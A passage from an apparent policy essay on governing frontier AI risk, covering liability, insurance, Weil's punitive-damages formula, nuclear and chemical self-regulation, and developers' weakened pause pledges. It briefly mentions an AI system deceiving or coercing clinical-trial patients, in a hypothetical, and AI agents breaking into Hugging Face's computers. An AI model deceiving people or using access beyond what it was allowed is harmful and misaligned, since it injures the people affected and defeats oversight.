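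Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, arguing that developers must slow down when safeguards can't keep pace. Amodei wrote that the most effective method was to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This is almost exactly what Barnett said a trapped developer would ask for. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei. Nadella, one of Barnett's examples of a conventional executive, supported "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right". Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

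TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the companies named a model that it would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagship models that month, before the essay appeared. Barnett's test allows for this apparent hypocrisy, since a trapped developer keeps racing until a limit binds everyone. But a developer with no intention of slowing down could behave the same way. Statements like these are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence than support for a specific rule that would bind the developer itself.

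### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suggest that calls for a slowdown may serve developers' commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies, because new ones couldn't afford to comply. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best way to attract investors. If all the developers slowed down together, each could save money without falling behind.

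These motives are plausible, but they don't refute the commons explanation, because a limit on a commons, such as a fee on satellites or a limit on fishing boats, normally benefits those who already use it. If AI developers are in a similar position, a limit would raise their profits as well as reduce the danger.

Looking at which companies support a slowdown doesn't help much either, because a leader might want one to preserve its lead and a company that has fallen behind might want one to catch up. The details of a proposal are more informative. A rule that makes only the largest developers admit outside inspectors, or wait before training a much stronger model, burdens the leaders most, while a rule that requires the same paperwork from every developer burdens small companies most. Some of the developers' requests would help them commercially. According to Willison, Anthropic has called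 for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the output of a rival's. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would certainly protect Anthropic from cheap imitators.

Some people who ask for a slowdown have no business to protect. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together to control the pace of AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs. Commercial interest can't explain why these people ask for a slowdown, though it may explain why some executives do.

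### Limits that protect outsiders

Even if developers pass Barnett's test, the test shows only part of the problem. A developer has a reason to lobby for a limit that protects it from its rivals' accidents, but not for one that protects only the public. If developers had never asked for a limit, their losses from each other's accidents might have been small, but the public's losses could still have been huge.

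In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required all developers of the largest models that did business in the state to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. The same year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws.

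The opposition to SB 1047 is what one would expect from companies that didn't want to pay for harm to outsiders, but a company could also oppose the bill for other reasons. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and in 2024 developers had much less evidence of danger than they had two years later.

That change in the evidence may also explain why Barnett's test gave different results in 2025 and 2026. A developer that thinks the danger is small has no reason to want a limit, however fierce the competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms want to slow down together only once the hazard is high enough. Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 follows the same pattern.

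## Can liability and insurance make developers carry the cost?

A government that wants safer AI can make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own pace. When a developer can afford to pay for an accident, the main obstacle is proving that the developer was at fault. For disasters that no company could pay for, the developer would have to pay in advance, or its rivals would have to share the cost.

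### Strict liability for AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for extending strict liability to frontier AI. Under strict liability, someone has to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's examples are a person whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand and a person who injures a passer-by while blasting with dynamite.

US courts generally ask instead whether the developer was negligent. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim must then identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that deciding not to build the system doesn't count as one. If the developer can't explain why a model misbehaved, a victim is unlikely to find the missing precaution. According to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts also tend to judge a company's care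 by what the rest of its industry does. If no developer isolates its dangerous tests properly, a court may therefore find that none was negligent.

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had taken reasonable care. It would therefore have a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered, and to hold a system back if it couldn't find any. US courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a large risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using a chatbot is now too common to qualify, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a court could plausibly apply the rule to training and release. A legislature could do the same, and developers would then know the rule before the first accident, whereas courts must wait for a suitable case, which may take years.

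Strict liability still doesn't help a victim who can't show which model caused the harm, and it adds little when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

Partly for these reasons, the policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments write proper safety rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the risk developers impose on others. This argument is convincing only if liability can cover the disasters that matter most, and Weil proposes a way to make it do so.

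### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Punitive damages are money that a court awards a victim on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil wants courts to use them to charge developers for the risk of disasters after which nobody could sue, such as human extinction. Courts would do this after a smaller accident that revealed the same kind of danger.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and several fall ill. The developer presumably released the system believing that it would behave, and was lucky that it misbehaved only in a limited way. If releasing it carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, Weil would have the developer pay one millionth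 of the cost of extinction, split among the injured patients, on top of compensation for their injuries.

One patient's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. C_P is the harm to this patient, and C_T is the total harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how closely the patient's injury is related to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the patient's expected harm also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the larger danger by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

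At the earlier figure of $80,000tn for eight billion lives, N is $80bn. Suppose 100 patients suffer $1m of harm each. Half fell ill because the system deceived them (an E_P of 0.9) and half because it made an ordinary dosing error (an E_P of 0.3). The average E_P is 0.6, so each deceived patient receives $1.2bn and each of the others $0.4bn, plus $1m in compensation.

The sums give the developer the right incentive, though they look absurd as compensation. Halving the chance of extinction would save it $40bn, even if just as many patients fell ill, while halving the number of patients who fell ill without making extinction less likely would save it only $50m.

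Somebody would have to estimate N. Weil suggests that model evaluators consider each route to disaster and estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. If there is a 1% chance that a model could design a deadly virus, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, this route adds 1 in 1 million to the total. The court would use what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system, so in principle a developer couldn't reduce its bill by refusing to run tests. But two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, so one might put the bill in this example at $80bn and the other at $800bn.

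The formula can also undercharge developers, because Weil proposes to measure C_T by the harm the system actually did. The developer would then pay the full N if a revealing accident happened, and nothing if it didn't. With a 10% chance of such an accident, it would expect to pay only $8bn for a risk valued at $80bn. To make up the difference, a court would have to charge $800bn after each accident, which would bankrupt most developers. Developers couldn't afford the damages for large risks either. For a system with a 10% chance of causing extinction, N would be $8,000tn. Punitive damages can therefore charge a developer properly only for risks that are small or that reliably cause lesser accidents first.

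Readers of Weil's summary on the discussion site LessWrong worried about the second condition. Weil conceded that the scheme wouldn't work very well if developers expected few small accidents before a catastrophe. It could even encourage a developer to prevent the small, revealing accidents without making the catastrophe much less likely. Weil would give heavy weight to E_P, so that victims receive little for an injury unrelated to the larger danger. This helps divide the money among victims, but it doesn't affect a developer that prevents every revealing accident, because nobody would have grounds to sue.

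US law is a further obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts have never based punitive damages on a disaster that didn't happen, and that they can't waive the requirement of malice or recklessness for AI alone. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The deceived patients in the example would get 1,200 times their compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute would also be subject to that limit.

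### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine these damages with compulsory insurance, and the required cover would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026) about a talk by Weil. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy. The insurer would be a more cautious decision-maker and could restrain a developer that didn't believe in the danger.

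Insurance also makes a judgment-proof firm pay for some of the harm it couldn't afford to compensate, because the firm pays the premium whether or not the disaster happens. In the earlier example of five firms, a disaster costs the firm that causes it $100bn and the public $1,000bn. Suppose that firm is worth $100bn, so the disaster would leave nothing for the victims. A measure that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $1bn to the firm. Now suppose the law requires $500bn of cover and the insurer prices it exactly by risk. The measure then also reduces the premium by $5bn, so it is worth $6bn to the firm. The firm would now buy the measure for $3bn, which it wouldn't have done without the law, but it still wouldn't pay $8bn.

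| Compulsory cover | What the measure is worth to the firm | At a price of $3bn | At a price of $8bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | refuses | refuses |
| $20bn | $1.2bn | refuses | refuses |
| $500bn | $6bn | buys | refuses |
| $1,000bn | $11bn | buys | buys |

The second row is the most realistic. Trout found that the largest liability policies seem to cover a few billion dollars, and no company seems to have more than $20bn of cover in total. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1,100bn of spare capital to cover every risk they insure. Trout has suggested elsewhere that a government could sell cover above the commercial limit, but the premium would then be much like one of Pigou's taxes.

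The figures in the table also depend on the insurer noticing the safety measure and reducing the premium. If it charged every firm the same, insurance could give firms less reason to pay for safety, which insurers call moral hazard. A firm worth $1,100bn could pay for the whole public loss itself, so the measure is worth $11bn to it without insurance. If it bought $500bn of cover at a flat price, the insurer would pay half of the public loss, and the measure would be worth only $6bn to the firm. The firm would then turn down an $8bn measure that it would have bought without insurance.

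### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have sometimes helped reduce the harm they insure against. In the United States, car insurers set up a research institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them about 30% safer still. Insurance also seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, and the Texas drilling law described earlier worked partly through insurance.

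In other cases, insurers have helped their customers avoid blame rather than prevent harm. After cyberattacks, some have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on how not to get sued. For routine pollution, as opposed to large accidents, insurance has sometimes led firms to pollute more.

Trout explains the difference by what is cheapest for the insurer, which can reduce its payouts either by preventing harm or by defeating claims. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, which makes prevention relatively more attractive. Insurers also work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention than the rest. Competition can discourage research, because a rival can wait for the results and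 then offer the safer customer a lower price. Mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best record, since the owners keep what they save by preventing accidents.

Insurers also do better with known dangers, even ones they can't measure well. Before September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. But they judged the risk of nuclear accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

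Trout argues from this evidence that a broad duty to insure against AI accidents, with policies of around $100m, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters, and the biggest technology companies would buy the cover from their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to insure. Each would need at least $2bn of cover against named catastrophes and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to create a joint pool.

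Trout works for a company that insures AI and would probably benefit from such a law, but the narrow version follows from the evidence. It is less clear that $2bn is enough to matter. Even if the premium matched the risk, cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point would save a developer only $20m a year, which is trivial for a company with Anthropic's cash reserves. A policy of that size would have to improve safety through the insurer's conditions. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company unless its staff need more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could similarly require isolated test environments or outside inspections, if it knew which precautions worked.

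Trout concedes that an insurer would struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones, because nearly all the expertise is inside the companies. The insurer could still charge more for larger operations and for use in riskier industries. Such crude premiums wouldn't reward care, but they would make a developer reconsider releasing its models so widely.

### Nuclear power's capped liability

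The US nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since 1957. Electricity companies had been reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it to them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes the owner of a reactor responsible for all the public's claims after an accident but limits how much the industry has to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers:

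| Source of compensation | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500m |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, equally | Up to about $158m per reactor, or $15.0bn |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | The same owners | Up to about $0.8bn |
| Anything above the resulting cap of $16.3bn | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

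Owners need to pay no more than $24.7m per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

No accident has yet caused more public damage than the first layer could cover. The most expensive was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which the insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away and asked them to return whatever they didn't use. Some families sent back several thousand dollars in all. Supporters of the Act say it pays victims more reliably and quickly than ordinary lawsuits would.

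Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90bn. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8bn, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear at least $42bn.

The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an accident that does $90bn of damage, the cap saves its owner about $7m a year in expected costs, several times the average insurance premium of $1.1m for a site with one reactor. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, the subsidy is only about $74,000 a year.

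The pool also hardly increases an owner's reason to run its own reactor safely, a weakness that critics of the cap seldom mention. Every reactor pays the same, so the owner of a single reactor contributes about 1% of the pooled money whether the accident happens at its own plant or at someone else's. The pool gives the other owners a reason to care about that plant's safety, but the owner's own incentive comes mainly from the fear of losing an expensive plant, from government inspectors and from private insurers, which inspect reactors and charge more for those they rate as riskier.

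The cap would also be harder to justify for AI. Congress offered it to persuade companies to enter an industry they were avoiding, but AI developers have not needed that encouragement.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool without a fixed cap. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. US states already use a similar system to protect the customers of insurers that fail.

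In the example of five firms, suppose that the firm at fault is worth $120bn and its four rivals are worth $400bn each. After the disaster, the firm has $20bn left for the victims. The remaining $980bn of public loss falls on the rivals, who owe $245bn each and can just afford it. A measure that cuts this firm's risk by one percentage point then has a very different value to the industry:

| | Without shared liability | With shared liability |
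|---|---|---|
| Worth to the firm itself | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Worth to each rival | $1bn | $3.45bn |
| Worth to all five firms together | $5.2bn | $15bn |

The proposal therefore shifts the public's loss onto rival firms, which can deal with it by agreement. Together, the five would now be willing to pay up to the measure's full value to society, so they would buy it even at $8bn. At $3bn, a single rival would gain by paying for it alone.

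This is why Friedman expects developers to watch one another. They might agree on safety standards and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, because a rival's use of these tools would protect them too. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. Developers might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing fiercely for clients.

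However, the first row of the table doesn't change. The firm at fault has no more reason than before to take care on its own, so any improvement depends on whether its rivals can make it more careful. They would need to see inside its laboratories, and each would prefer the others to do the work and take the blame for interfering.

The nuclear industry offers a partial test. Congress introduced the pooled payments in 1975, but Trout points out that the owners set up a mutual insurer and an effective system for policing one another only after Three Mile Island. The test is weak because an owner could then owe at most $5m per reactor. A developer that might owe $245bn would presumably be more attentive.

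Rivals could also protect themselves by hiding evidence. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, and embarrassing details about both began to come out in court. According to Trout, other owners of nuclear plants pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. Those owners were worried about the industry's reputation, and they would have had an even stronger reason to keep the details quiet if they had also been liable for the damages.

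Friedman discusses the danger that a developer would take more risks because its rivals would pay. The simplest safeguard is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything. But bankruptcy could pass its models and staff to a less careful company, so Friedman also considers having the rivals pay earlier, as a loan to the developer.

Two limits of the scheme are harder to fix. First, the rivals may not have enough money. If each of them was also worth only $120bn, the disaster would leave all five firms with $100bn for the victims, and the measure would be worth $6bn to them together, so they would refuse to buy it at $8bn, just as they would without the law. Second, the scheme depends on courts finding the first developer liable. Friedman notes that the rivals have little to fear if victims can't prove negligence.

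### The law at the end of 2026

Europe is about to move closer to strict liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective one can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When the technology is so complex that proving the claim would be excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

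The directive lets people, but not organisations, claim for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company couldn't claim. Unless a country decides otherwise, a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be an important defence for AI developers, who often can't explain their systems' behaviour.

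The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would still have required victims to show that somebody was at fault, but it would have made it easier for them to get evidence and to link the fault to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and governments harmed by AI therefore still depend mostly on each country's ordinary liability rules.

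Members of the US Congress have proposed both widening and narrowing developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on their models and make mistakes. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. Neither bill seems to have become law. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models as safe.

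Of these two approaches, wider liability fits the evidence better. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix mistakes that annoy doctors and lawyers, so the RISE Act might do only limited harm, and its disclosure rule could be useful. But neither federal bill would do much about a disaster whose damages no developer could pay.

Insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks that they never meant to cover. Trout reported in late 2025 that ordinary business policies would probably pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false information from a chatbot, because few policies mentioned AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. More insurers were therefore adding explicit exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, was preparing some for generative AI. Other insurers, including the large firms Munich Re and Chubb, had begun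 to sell policies specifically for AI, but these covered only small and medium-sized product failures.

Trout considers it almost certain that most existing policies already exclude several kinds of catastrophe, including acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. An insurer that would pay nothing if a developer's model shut down a power grid has no financial reason to check whether the model could do it.

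## Can rival developers restrain themselves without government?

Liability and compulsory insurance depend on courts and legislatures, which may take years to act. Developers could move sooner by agreeing among themselves on tests, safeguards or a slower pace. People who share a pasture or a fishery often make such agreements work. The owners of American nuclear plants also made one work, but a regulator backed it. AI developers have so far tended to weaken their promises.

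### Ostrom's conditions

Hardin thought that herdsmen on a shared pasture couldn't save it without coercion. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which the users of a commons had saved it themselves. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) also describes laboratory experiments in which people who shared a resource took too much of it when they were anonymous and couldn't communicate. Once they could talk, they took less and earned more, although their promises weren't binding.

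According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, fishers at Port Lincoln in Australia cut their catch limits for tuna and lobster, and their profits rose.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that lasting arrangements tend to share. Failed arrangements usually lack them, according to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*. They include clear membership, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Frontier AI does poorly on most of them.

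Membership is the most promising, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they could all meet in one room. But unlike a village that can turn strangers away from its pasture, AI developers can't stop a newcomer from training a model. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index come from the United States, China and France, and an agreement among the American ones would leave the others free to catch up.

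Developers are harder to monitor than herders. A herder can count the neighbours' cattle, but a developer trains its models in data centres that its rivals can't enter, and may use a model for months before releasing it. Rivals would find it even harder to see which tests the developer had skipped.

In many of Ostrom's cases, a first offender paid only a token fine, while a repeat offender could lose the right to use the resource. Small fines are easy to impose, and they reassure other users that someone is checking for violations. No industry body can fine an AI developer or deny it anything it needs.

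Developers also have no agreed way to settle disputes. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers' proposals for a joint pause don't specify what would start it, what would end it or who would decide.

Villagers also have time to learn. If they allow too many cattle one year, they can allow fewer the next, but AI developers might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

### The nuclear inspectors

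After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that owned American nuclear plants feared that another accident at any plant could close them all. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO changed the industry.

Around 2010, INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and gave the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down.

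Plants with bad grades also paid higher premiums to the owners' mutual insurer, and their executives could lose their jobs. From 1984 INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about safety problems at its Peach Bottom plant, where some workers slept on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

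In the 1980s, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that output later rose to about 91% of the maximum and that the average reactor no longer had any automatic shutdowns.

INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC also tightened its supervision, for example by stationing at least two inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. Owners had a commercial motive too, since they sell more electricity when a reactor keeps running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

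### The chemical industry's promise

Chemical companies also had a reputation to repair. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. The programme recommended more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled none of them for falling short.

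King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type. Members tended to be large, well-known firms, and they polluted more than similar firms to begin with.

Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved their performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because few firms joined or left the programme during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. Still, none of the tests showed that the programme reduced pollution.

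A later, less favourable study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing several years of progress.

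The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted 304 accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of them, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 at other plants, but more hazardous firms may have been more likely to join. After adjusting for this, the economists estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. Matching similar plants instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

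Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to who bears the costs. Fewer accidents reduce a company's liability and insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents cheaply. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from it. Members had promised to reduce both, but they seem to have reduced only accidents, which was in their own interest.

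### Why one scheme worked better

King and Lenox think INPO succeeded because it was backed by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. Responsible Care had no such backing, and antitrust law limited its power to punish its members.

The chemical industry later added penalties and outside inspections. In the Tuck article, King reports that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents after certification became compulsory in 2005. Inspection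 alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and a company also has to lose something when it fails an inspection.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, doubts that other industries can copy it. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, points out that electricity companies served separate regions and so competed little. They also used nearly identical technology and had no secrets to protect from one another. AI developers differ on all these points except perhaps the technology:

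| | Nuclear owners | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the scheme | 26 | 130 in 1990 | No scheme with penalties; a handful of leading companies |
| Competition | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Trade secrets | Few | Many | Many |
| Who checks | Other owners, insurers and the NRC | At first, each company checked itself | Mostly the developers, with some outside testing |
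| Penalty for failing | Higher premiums, lost jobs or a shutdown | At first, none in practice | None from the industry |

The nuclear owners also acted only after an accident that frightened them all. AI developers' agents have carried out break-ins, but no incident has threatened to close the whole industry.

### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI, set out when two rival developers will both take care. Let *a* be what a developer gets if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks the other will take care with probability p, it should take care when

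pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

There are thus five things to change: the four payoffs and p itself, which Askell and colleagues call trust. Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is −6, *c* is 8 and *d* is 2. A developer then needs to be more than 80% sure of its rival. Moving any payoff by four points in the right direction lowers that figure:

| What changes | Payoffs | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a = 10, b = −6, c = 8, d = 2 | 80% |
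| Both gain more from taking care | a = 14 | 57% |
| A careful developer loses less if its rival cheats | b = −2 | 67% |
| Cheating a careful rival pays less | c = 4 | 57% |
| Both suffer more if both cut corners | d = −2 | 67% |
| All four | a = 14, b = −2, c = 4, d = −2 | Any at all |

If *c* were 12 instead of 8, the developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by cheating whatever the rival did, so trust would not help until somebody changed the payoffs.

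Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely: correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Cooperation is also easier when the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can later punish another for cheating. But if AI advances very quickly, they may not get the chance.

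They warn that real developers don't face a simple choice between taking care and cutting corners. A company can spend slightly less on testing each month without crossing any clear line, and its rivals may disagree about whether it has broken its word. INPO dealt with this problem by grading each plant and showing every executive the same grades.

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This was an attempt to change the payoffs directly, since a careful rival would have had less to fear from moving slowly near the end of the race. But OpenAI would have had to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it seems never to have invoked the promise.

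### Promises to pause

Developers later made more specific promises. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That December OpenAI said it would not continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

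At first, most of these promises didn't depend on what rivals did, but later versions often do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't.

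The Future of Life Institute also counts Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped such pledges. In February 2025 Meta had said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. One of the institute's reviewers called the companies' changes a "moving goalpost".

The companies' explanations resemble the theory of the race. Google DeepMind argued that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

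Anthropic's argument could be right, but the fact that rivals would continue is not enough to establish it. Suppose that each of five developers adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from about five points to four. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the risk from the other four then rises by more than 25%, perhaps because they no longer have a careful rival to learn from or because they hire its less cautious staff. They might instead become safer if competition from that rival had been pushing them to hurry. A developer that wants to keep selling its models has a commercial reason to favor the view that its rivals would become more dangerous.

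A conditional promise can be as good as an unconditional one. In Ostrom's cases, users often followed burdensome rules only as long as they believed that most others did. An offer to pause if rivals do can start a joint pause, whereas a company that pauses alone may soon give up. But OpenAI's 2025 clause allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, without promising stronger ones when a rival is careful. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could let all of them weaken their safeguards, and nothing in the clauses would require them to strengthen them again.

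### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers that promise to pause if others do also need a way to check whether the others have paused. Fudenberg and Koh suggested placing outside evaluators inside the developers so that a rival would have less time to race in secret. Amodei has proposed a law that would require such evaluators.

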